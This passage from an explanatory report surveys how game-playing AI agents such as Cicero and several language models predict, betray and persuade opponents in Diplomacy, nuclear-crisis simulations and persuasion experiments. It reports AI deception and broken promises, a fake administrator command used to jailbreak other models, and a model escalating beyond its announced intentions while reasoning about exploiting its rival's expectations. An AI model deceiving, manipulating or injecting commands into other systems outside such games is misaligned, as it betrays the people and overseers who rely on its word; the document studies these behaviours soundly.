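Kramár and colleagues therefore don't consider their population of Sanctioning Agents fully stable. If the agents kept learning, they might stop punishing others or start breaking contracts themselves. The more agents break contracts, the more an agent sacrifices by punishing them all. When the same players repeat a simple game many times, the threat of future punishment can keep cooperation stable, but these agents were only close to such a balance.

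DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy* suggests that playing several games against the same opponents, or keeping a record of each player's reputation, might help. Cicero's league made this difficult because players couldn't see each other's usernames during a game. A player Cicero had betrayed could take revenge in that game but wouldn't recognise Cicero in the next one.

The agents could also tell who deserved punishment more easily than people can. Their contracts stated exactly which moves were allowed, so the agents could detect every violation as soon as the players revealed their orders. People can check a promise to support an attack in the same way, but they often make vaguer promises, such as to work together against Austria. A player who attacks somebody else first may have broken such a promise, or may have a different idea of how to keep it.

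### Exploiting trust is different from predicting moves

BRBot exploits predictable moves by finding the best reply to habits that people already have. A Conditional Deviator can instead make its partner predictable by agreeing on a contract. The prediction is very reliable, but only while the partner trusts the deviator. The first betrayal may end that trust and prevent the method from working again.

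Whether a betrayal pays therefore depends on how the victim reacts afterwards. Suppose it gains an agent *g* percentage points immediately, and the victim's revenge costs the agent *c* points on each of the *n* turns that remain. The betrayal is worthwhile only if

*g* > *c* × *n*

If betraying an ally gains a player 3 points immediately and the ally's revenge then takes away 0.5 points per turn, betrayal leaves the player better off only when fewer than six turns remain. Real losses from revenge won't be the same every turn, but the calculation shows why the Learned Deviator usually waits until late in the game to betray.

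Kramár and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Vlad Niculae and colleagues as evidence that some human players also keep their promises until a decisive betrayal late in the game. This similarity doesn't show that people and agents reason in the same way, because the rules of Diplomacy reward players who wait until their victims can no longer retaliate.

Cicero's model could help it predict whether England would leave a centre undefended this turn, but not whether England would still want revenge two years later. An agent needs to predict both to profit from trust. The human games used to train Cicero are a less direct guide to revenge, because they show how people treated other people who had betrayed them, and a player who recognises an AI may be more or less forgiving.

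## Can people exploit the agents in return?

An agent that exploits people's habits also has habits, so people who play against it often enough may learn to predict its moves and find the best reply, as BRBot does against people. Gray and colleagues expected a strong agent to change the population it plays in. Other players might copy its style, and the more of them do so, the more useful it becomes to learn how to beat that style. The researchers therefore measured how much a determined opponent could gain against SearchBot, using first a trained program and then two human champions as opponents.

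### An agent trained to beat SearchBot

If six players follow fixed policies, the seventh can treat them as part of the environment and learn a best response by trial and error. This takes a huge number of games, and SearchBot needs at least a minute per turn even at its fastest settings. Gray and colleagues therefore used a substitute:

1. They recorded games in which SearchBot played all seven countries.
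2. They trained an imitation network on these games. This network, SearchBot-clone, is weaker than SearchBot but much faster, because it doesn't search.
3. They trained an exploiter, which started as a copy of the clone, to score as highly as possible against six clones.

The exploiter scored at least 42%, which is about 28 percentage points more than an equal share. A second exploiter, trained the same way against six copies of the blueprint, scored at least 54%.

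Neither figure measures SearchBot itself. The researchers think SearchBot is almost certainly much harder to exploit than its clone, which copies its moves without searching. But a trained exploiter only approximates a best response, so a better one might score higher. The 42% figure could therefore be too high or too low for SearchBot, and is only a rough guide to its weakness.

Randomness also gives SearchBot some protection. Each run of its search tends to strongly favour a few orders, but another run may favour different ones. Even an opponent who has the program's code can't tell which orders it will favour, because they don't know its random numbers. The average of 1,024 runs was 23 times less exploitable than the final policy of a single run on the opening turn, and 7.5 times less exploitable on the second. These figures apply only to the simplified one-turn game that SearchBot solves,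 so they don't cover an opponent who plans several turns ahead or gives orders that SearchBot didn't consider.

### Two champions against six copies

Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who came first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, each played alone against six copies of an agent. Between them they played 35 games against each of three agents, five with each country. With each country they played DipNet first, then the blueprint and finally SearchBot, so they had some practice before they faced the strongest agent.

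| Country played by the expert | Against six DipNets | Against six blueprints | Against six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 20.0% | 4.3% | 40.0% |
| Average of the other six countries | 42.3% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| All games | 39.1% | 22.5% | 5.7% |

Gray and colleagues conclude that SearchBot is "unexploitable by expert humans". The experts scored far less than the 14.3% they needed to break even. But all their points came from the five of the 35 games that they played as France, where they scored the equivalent of two outright wins.

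Suppose the human players won two games and scored nothing in the other 33. Players with a one in seven chance of winning each game would do this badly about 11% of the time, and players with a one in five chance only about 2% of the time. The test makes a large human advantage unlikely but can't rule out a small one. Five games are also too few to show whether SearchBot is particularly weak against France.

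The format also made exploitation difficult. A lone player facing six copies of one agent may struggle simply because the copies share the same habits, as each DORA did against six copies of the other. In an ordinary game, several people who knew SearchBot's habits could team up against one copy of it. One weakness they could exploit is that SearchBot sometimes keeps attacking players it needs as allies against a leader. The researchers suggest this may be because its network receives only the board and the latest moves, so it can't predict well how players will respond to being attacked.

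### One person against six Ciceros

In full-press games, people can also test how an agent reacts to a broken promise. In a published video, an expert player plays against six copies of Cicero, knowing that they are AI agents. The blog post *On the Diplomacy AI* analyses the game in detail.

The expert played Russia. When Austria didn't answer his messages one turn, he feared an attack and moved into Galicia, which he had agreed to keep empty. This led to a war that nearly eliminated him. According to the post, the move was a mistake because a program has no reason to go silent, whatever it is planning. But the expert may have been right to worry, since Markus Zijlstra recalls that the value filter silenced Cicero before a betrayal.

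In the spring of 1904, he began to ask himself what a bot would do. He had noticed that Cicero took little or no revenge for earlier betrayals. Its copies sometimes threatened to hand their centres to another player, but they mostly didn't carry out these threats. He could therefore take whatever centres he could reach without worrying much about the rest of the game.

One reader of the research argued that this was precisely why he won, but a single game can't establish that. *On the Diplomacy AI* also credits a timely Italian attack on Austria, a French attack on England and a lucky guess at a crucial moment. Another reader doubted that Cicero would score higher if it were more vindictive. Revenge hurts the agent that takes it, as DeepMind's Sanctioning Agents showed, so it helps that agent only if it prevents enough betrayals.

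### A reputation Cicero didn't earn

Noam Brown, one of Cicero's developers, replied that the team had not designed or evaluated the agent for the setting shown in the video. They built Cicero for anonymous games with a large pool of players, where nobody knows which player is a program or whether any of them is. People in such a game can reasonably assume that anyone they betray might retaliate. Cicero benefits from this "tit-for-tat reputation" without having to retaliate itself.

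An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a betrayal gains a player 3 points of the final score, and a vengeful victim later takes away 5. If 80% of people take revenge, betrayal loses 1 point on average. Now replace some of the player's six opponents with agents that never take revenge:

| Opponents who never take revenge | Chance that a random victim takes revenge | Average gain from betrayal |
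|---|---|---|
| None of six | 80% | −1.0 |
| One of six | 67% | −0.3 |
| Two of six | 53% | +0.3 |
| The victim is a known agent | 0% | +3.0 |

A single hidden agent is as safe from betrayal as everyone else, although it never takes revenge. *On the Diplomacy AI* therefore calls such agents free riders. With two of them in the game, betraying a random neighbour becomes profitable, and the vengeful people also lose some of their protection. An agent loses its protection once players can identify it.

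### Would a more mixed policy solve the problem?

Brown also explained that Cicero plans as if it is anonymous. As with Diplodocus, the players it models don't know its λ. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives a range of 0.001 to 0.3 for the λ these players expect, and 0.003 for the λ Cicero uses to choose its orders. If everyone knew which player was the program, the modelled players should know Cicero's true λ. According to Brown, Cicero would then play a much more mixed policy that was harder to exploit.

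The two-town game shows why. The "hidden" rows below repeat earlier results, in which the modelled defender expects the attacker to have the same λ as its own. In the "known" rows, the defender expects the attacker's actual λ.

| Defender's λ | Attacker's λ | Chance of striking B | Score if people guard A 70% of the time | Score if they always guard B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, hidden | 96% | 0.69 | 0.04 |
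| 1 | 0.1, known | 79% | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.01, hidden | 84% | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.01, known | 54% | 0.52 | 0.46 |

A defender who knows how strongly the attacker pursues its score will guard B more often, so the attacker has to vary its strikes. The attacker then becomes harder to punish but scores less against people who keep their old habits. It varies its strikes more when the modelled defender adapts readily, as in the last two rows. How much more Cicero would vary its play therefore depends on how quickly people adapt in its model of them.

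The reply doesn't fully answer the objection about revenge. A more mixed policy makes this turn's moves harder to predict, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to fear what Cicero will do three turns after a betrayal. The change might not even make Cicero's play very mixed. In the procedure Bakhtin and colleagues published, Cicero picks the single set of orders that scores best against its forecast, so its moves vary mainly because the forecast relies on random samples. Brown predicts how a modified Cicero would behave but reports no games with one.

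### When people know, remember and compare notes

Games between people shaped Cicero's predictions, and those games become a less reliable guide if players change their behaviour because Cicero is there. Retraining on newer games would help, but people could then adapt again. A program that keeps adjusting to players' latest habits may cycle through the same strategies, as best responses do in Colonel Blotto.

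*More Victories, Less Cooperation* offers some evidence of what happens when people recognise the agent. In those 24 games, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked players to guess which opponents were AI agents, and the players reliably identified Cicero. USC Viterbi links the extra lies people told Cicero to the moment they recognised it. Cicero still won most of the games, so its tactics worked even without anonymity. But copies of Cicero always held at least three of the seven seats, so people had little chance to gang up on a single agent.

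A blog post titled *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed* suggests repeating Meta's league study with a warning to players. Its author points out that Cicero could do better or worse if players knew which one it was. They might attack it because it seemed weak or dangerous, or seek it out as an ally that spots opportunities they would miss. Mike Lewis of Meta told the author that in internal games the program was sometimes surprisingly hard to spot, even for people who knew what to look for. Players in the later study had an easier task because they had longer turns and several copies to observe.

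Short games also hid some weaknesses. *On the Diplomacy AI* predicts that Cicero would do worse with longer negotiations, because five minutes is plenty for a computer but leaves people little time to think. With more time, people could also exploit its honesty. Cicero's messages usually match its current plan, so a player who knows this can ask about it every turn. The value filter may block a revealing answer, but a player who knows about the filter can treat silence as a warning. Once one player discovers such a trick and tells others, they can all use it in their first game against Cicero, while Cicero's networks stay the same.

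### A warning system for suspicious offers

People can also use an agent's calculations to defend themselves. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan and colleagues turn Cicero's value function into a lie detector called CTRL-D, short for Counterfactual RL against Deception. It is the system behind the bait, switch and edge scores described earlier, and it judges a message in three steps:

1. A parser extracts the orders that the message requests and promises.
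2. Cicero's value function estimates the recipient's score *u*ᵣ and the proposer's score *u*ₚ in different versions of the turn:

   bait = *u*ᵣ(accept, keep) − *u*ᵣ(refuse, keep)

   switch = *u*ᵣ(accept, keep) − *u*ᵣ(accept, break)

   edge = *u*ₚ(accept, break) − *u*ₚ(refuse, break)

3. A small neural network combines these three values with a numerical summary of the message's wording and decides whether to flag it as a lie.

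In each pair of brackets, the first word describes what the recipient does and the second what the proposer does. If the recipient refuses, the program uses orders that Cicero would be likely to choose in that position. These formulas give the earlier scores for Austria's offer to Turkey, counted in centres. Turkey gains 1 if both sides carry out the plan, loses 1 if Austria betrays it and gets 0 if it stays at home. Bait is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, and switch is 1 − (−1) = 2. Austria gains 1 from its betrayal only if Turkey accepts, so edge is also 1.

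The table below gives the full results of the test on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of lies that the method flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| CTRL-D with orders extracted by people | 96.0% | 30.0% |
| Earlier neural network by Peskov and colleagues | 26.3% | 17.1% |
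| Llama 3.1 judging messages directly | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 comparing messages with Cicero's forecast | 14.7% | 6.5% |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. With so few flags, the true precision could plausibly be as low as 75%. On a larger set of games from Meta, where reviewers compared promises with final orders, precision was 72.7%. The Llama model was small, with 8 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence of what current language models could do.

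A message that CTRL-D flags deserves suspicion, but the lack of a flag is only weak evidence that a message is honest. Of the 980 messages it didn't flag, 61 (6.2%) were lies, compared with 8% of all messages. In 41 of those 61, the parser found no concrete proposal to evaluate.

Another limit is that bait, switch and edge measure how tempting a betrayal is, and a loyal player may face the same temptation as a treacherous one. In the one false alarm, Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia but kept its promise.

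Wongkamjan and colleagues want such warnings to make people question an offer before committing to it, but haven't tested this in live games. The detector would probably have missed Cicero's North Sea promise, because the promise didn't ask England to give any particular order.

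## Do language-model agents exploit other players, in the game and outside it?

Cicero's developers needed records of more than 40,000 human games to teach it how people play and talk. A general-purpose language model, like those behind commercial chatbots, can play Diplomacy without those records. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether such models persuade or betray one another in the game. Other studies have looked at how models treat rivals in simulated conflicts and how well they persuade people.

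### Playing from a description of the board

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, present a *harness*, which is software that turns each position into text and turns a language model's answers into orders. Each turn has four steps:

1. Read the position: the text lists all units and supply centres. For each of the model's own units, it adds the nearest enemy units, the nearest centres to capture and the legal moves.
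2. Negotiate: all seven models write at the same time, either privately or to everyone, typically for three rounds.
3. Update the diary: each model summarises the talks in a private diary, noting which moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to make them. It also rates every other power as an enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or an ally.
4. Write orders: the model explains its reasoning and lists its orders. It relies on its own summary of the talks because it no longer sees the full conversation.

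The diary and the ratings are the closest thing these agents have to an opponent model. They contain no probabilities, so an agent playing Turkey that rates Austria as friendly has no estimate of how likely Austria is to support an attack on Rumania. The harness doesn't calculate which orders would score best either, so the language model has to judge this itself.

DipLLM, another agent from 2025, is also built on a language model, but its developers fine-tuned it towards equilibrium play. Duffy and colleagues count it among the systems that still need training on the game. Like SearchBot, it looks for orders that work against good replies rather than orders that exploit a particular opponent's mistakes. The models in the harness have neither this training nor a record of human habits. If they exploit anyone, they rely on general knowledge and what they notice during the game.

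To compare models, Duffy and colleagues had each one play France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small model with 24 billion parameters. A model scored one point for each year it survived up to 1925 and one for each centre it held at the end, plus a bonus for winning early. A France that reached 1925 with six centres would score 31. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2, Kimi-K2 40.6 and Mistral-Small 31.1. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may play quite differently.

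The prompts also made a large difference. Playing as France, Devstral-Small won three of ten games under the standard prompts and nine of ten when the prompts urged it to attack and told it that holding never wins. An aggressive style in such tests may therefore come from the prompt as much as from the model.

In the article that launched the harness on Every, the harness's creator describes o3 as scheming and manipulating other models, and Claude as often choosing peace over victory. But the scores don't show that o3 gained by talking. Its lead over Kimi-K2 was 3.1 points in games without messages and only 0.65 in games with them. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to attack its allies. This is possible, but the difference between the two leads could easily be chance, since it is only about 0.9 standard errors, judging by the reported p-values.

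### Can one model talk another round?

Duffy and colleagues tested persuasion in a prepared position from 1920, in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one negotiation phase to improve their ratings of Turkey, using a method the researchers had chosen. Mistral-Small played the other six powers. The researchers ran 20 trials of each method with each model that played Turkey, and counted an attempt as successful if a power's rating moved away from "enemy" at all.

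Lies and apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy and fairness, which rarely worked. The sixth method was a *jailbreak*, a message designed to make a language model ignore its normal instructions. Turkey inserted a fake command from an administrator telling the recipient to obey. This shifted ratings more than twice as far as the next best method.

Duffy and colleagues report that the jailbreak succeeded 31% of the time and lies 11%. They also say the jailbreak worked about as often as the best ordinary method, which fits these figures only if apologies worked almost three times as often as lies.

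The fake command resembles the thank-you note that Russia used to mislead an imitation model playing England. People have different weaknesses from models, so success with this method is little evidence of an ability to persuade people.

The experiment also measured only ratings and ended after the negotiation, so it doesn't show whether a power that had upgraded Turkey to "neutral" would have stopped attacking it. The researchers had already chosen Turkey's method, so Turkey didn't have to work out which one would succeed with a particular listener. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive, but only against one small model.

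### Which promises the models broke

To measure promise-keeping, Duffy and colleagues used one copy of GPT-4o to find the promises France made and another to judge whether its next orders kept them. They examined eight games for each of four models. The table shows the share of each kind of promise that the model broke:

| Model playing France | Defence, such as a non-aggression pact | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support for a unit |
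|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. These rates can't be compared with the earlier ones for Cicero and people, which were shares of all messages, including those without a promise.

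All four models broke promises of support and joint attack most often. Duffy and colleagues think the models may understand the strategic cost of such promises and break those that would restrict them most. A simpler explanation is that promises of support are harder to keep. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but a promise of support requires exactly the right order. Between 6% and 14% of the orders in the main comparison were invalid, and the models had particular trouble with support orders. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some of these betrayals were probably mistakes.

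The first two columns are better evidence of betrayal, because a player usually has to act to break a non-aggression pact. The models differ considerably in these columns. Kimi-K2 broke about half of its defence promises, and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke fewer than a fifth. Kimi-K2 also promised more joint attacks, but this explains little of its higher overall rate of broken promises, since it would still have broken about 48% with Gemini's mix of promises.

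The judge adds some uncertainty. Three versions of GPT-4o with different temperature settings agreed on 84% of a sample of 50 messages, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. Versions of the same model may also make the same mistakes in reading messages.

Two of Kimi-K2's games suggest that it treats weak and strong opponents differently. As France, it threatened Italy, played by Devstral-Small, and demanded that Italy withdraw two armies. Italy complied, but Kimi-K2 invaded anyway in 1908. As Turkey, it gave up Constantinople to Russia, played by o3, in return for a ceasefire, although it could have defended the city. It also told Russia about Italy's plans before leaving the game. Russia kept attacking and eliminated Turkey in 1905.

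Duffy and colleagues suggest that Kimi-K2 may be assessing how strong its opponents are. But Kimi-K2 also played a different country in each game, in a different position, and received different messages, so it may have been responding to its prospects on the board or to o3's threatening tone. Replaying the same position with a different model as the neighbour would help to tell these explanations apart.

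### Talking like a successful human player

Li and colleagues, whose labels for human messages came up earlier, compared how people and language models negotiate. They group their eight tactics by Aristotle's three kinds of appeal:

| Appeal | Tactics |
|---|---|
| Ethos (credibility) | Discussing moves, sharing information about other players |
| Logos (argument) | Reasoning about past or future moves |
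| Pathos (emotion) | Building rapport, apologising, sharing personal thoughts, complimenting, reassuring |

The researchers used these tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres in a given year and were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Talk about moves was again the most useful predictor, followed by rapport, and reassurance also helped.

Li and colleagues also compared winners with losers who held the same number of centres, and found that winners still used the tactics more often. This weakens the earlier objection that players talk this way because they are already doing well, but doesn't remove it, since two players with eight centres each can have very different prospects.

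To compare language models with people, the researchers took 1,000 negotiations from human games and had three models write replies for one of the players. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, came closest to the human mix of tactics. A smaller model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 was furthest from it, particularly in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three matched people poorly in their use of reassurance and personal thoughts.

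Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 18,420 pieces of dialogue from players who had gained centres. The models' style became more human, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies. But the fine-tuned models didn't play any games, so we don't know whether the new style would win them more centres.

Duffy and colleagues didn't test their models against people either, so neither study shows whether a general language model could repeat Cicero's success in its 2022 league, or whether such a model's methods would work on human players at all.

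*SLS-Bench v1*, a self-published benchmark, gives a reason not to treat success against other models as evidence of success against people. It tests models on So Long Sucker, another game of alliances and betrayal. Gemini 3 won 70% of its games against other models but only 3.7% against people, while Qwen3 fell from 50% to 9.4%. *SLS-Bench v1* concludes that Gemini's fake alliances fool other models but not people. This is weak evidence, since the benchmark is described as exploratory and the win rates depend on how experienced the human players were.

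### What the game supplies

Diplomacy gives an agent several advantages that it may not have elsewhere:

| Advantage | How it helps in Diplomacy | What is often different in life |
|---|---|---|
| Known payoffs | An agent can estimate what each outcome is worth to every player | People have several goals and may not reveal them |
| Recorded human play | An imitation model can learn from tens of thousands of games | Most negotiations are private, and each may be about something different |
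| Anonymity | Opponents can't recognise an agent that betrayed them in an earlier game | People know each other or can check a reputation |
| A fixed end | An agent can betray a partner when little time remains for revenge | The relationship may continue indefinitely |

Some situations outside the game come close to these conditions. A company that haggles with strangers online knows its own profit on each sale, can keep a record of every conversation, and may never deal with the customer again. The methods used in Diplomacy would probably transfer more easily to this company than to two governments that have dealt with each other for decades. But the company doesn't know what a sale is worth to the customer, whereas a Diplomacy agent can estimate the other player's score as easily as its own.

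### Forecasting a rival in a crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied how language models reason about rivals in a confrontation between two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, and each model played one of these against a copy of itself. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next action. It then announced what it intended to do and chose its actual action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose simultaneously.

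The models picked from 30 described actions. For the analysis, Payne placed these on a scale that runs up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with 125 for nuclear threats and 450 for the use of tactical nuclear weapons. The table shows how far the forecasts were from the rival's actual actions on average in games without a deadline. It also gives each model's wins and losses against the other two:

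| Model | Average forecast error, no deadline | Wins and losses, no deadline | Wins and losses, with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Claude's behaviour looks most like the exploitation of trust. Its low-level actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at levels between 200 and 500, its actions exceeded what it had announced in 70% of cases. Its rivals had records of its earlier actions but didn't adapt.

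Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, a blog post about the study, quotes Claude's private reasoning on one such turn. Claude wrote that the other side probably expected restraint and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation". If this text reflects how Claude made its choice, Claude was using an estimate of what its rival expected. But Claude may have made the same choice without this reasoning. Its aggression here contrasts with Claude's peaceful play in the Diplomacy games, so a model's conduct in one setting is a poor guide to its conduct in another.

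Deadlines changed the results greatly. In one game, GPT-5.2 had mostly shown restraint for 18 turns. Gemini predicted that it would stick to conventional forces on turn 19, but GPT-5.2 chose a large tactical nuclear attack, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war. Gemini had based its forecast on past behaviour, but GPT-5.2 now had little left to lose. Kramár and colleagues' agents that waited until late in the game to break contracts would also be hard to predict from their records. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

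The simulations measure how well models predict other models, but not whether models can predict people or whether good forecasts win games. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 forecast much more accurately than Gemini, but it lost all four while Gemini won one. Claude had the best forecasts and the best results, but it was also more willing to escalate. A direct test would be to replace a model's forecasts with inaccurate ones and count how many more games it loses.

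The models also played leaders with assigned personalities, and the instructions described one leader as unpredictable. Some of the scheming may therefore have come from the assigned roles, much as the aggressive prompts changed play in Diplomacy.

### Persuading people without predicting them

The strongest evidence of influence on real people comes from outside games. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. The table shows how many points each kind of persuader shifted opinions, compared with a chat about something unrelated:

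| Persuader | Shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

(The AI figure is the average for the first two experiments.)

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

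In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

The AI seems to have won by supplying more information, not by understanding each person better. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

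These experiments measure how much a conversation changes attitudes or donations. They don't test opponent modelling, because the researchers gave the AI a fixed strategy and didn't ask it to predict how a particular person would react. It may have adapted its arguments during the conversation, but the design doesn't show how much this helped. The AI could influence people without a calculation like the one in Cicero's value filter or any record of their past behaviour.

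The results also don't show that the AI exploited anyone, because a person who changes their mind after learning something true may be better off. But participants were poor at noticing false claims, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. A manipulator could take advantage of this without knowing much about the people they targeted.

Most of the effect also faded. Five to ten months later, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants from the first three experiments again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new donation.

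In Diplomacy, by contrast, Cicero was less persuasive than people. This may be partly because its language model was far smaller than those of 2026. The players also knew that they might be talking to an AI, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-written didn't make them less persuasive. The tasks differ too. A participant in the policy experiments had little to lose by agreeing, and the AI could support its case with facts. A Diplomacy player who accepts a proposal may lose a centre that turn, and facts can't prove that the other player will keep a promise.
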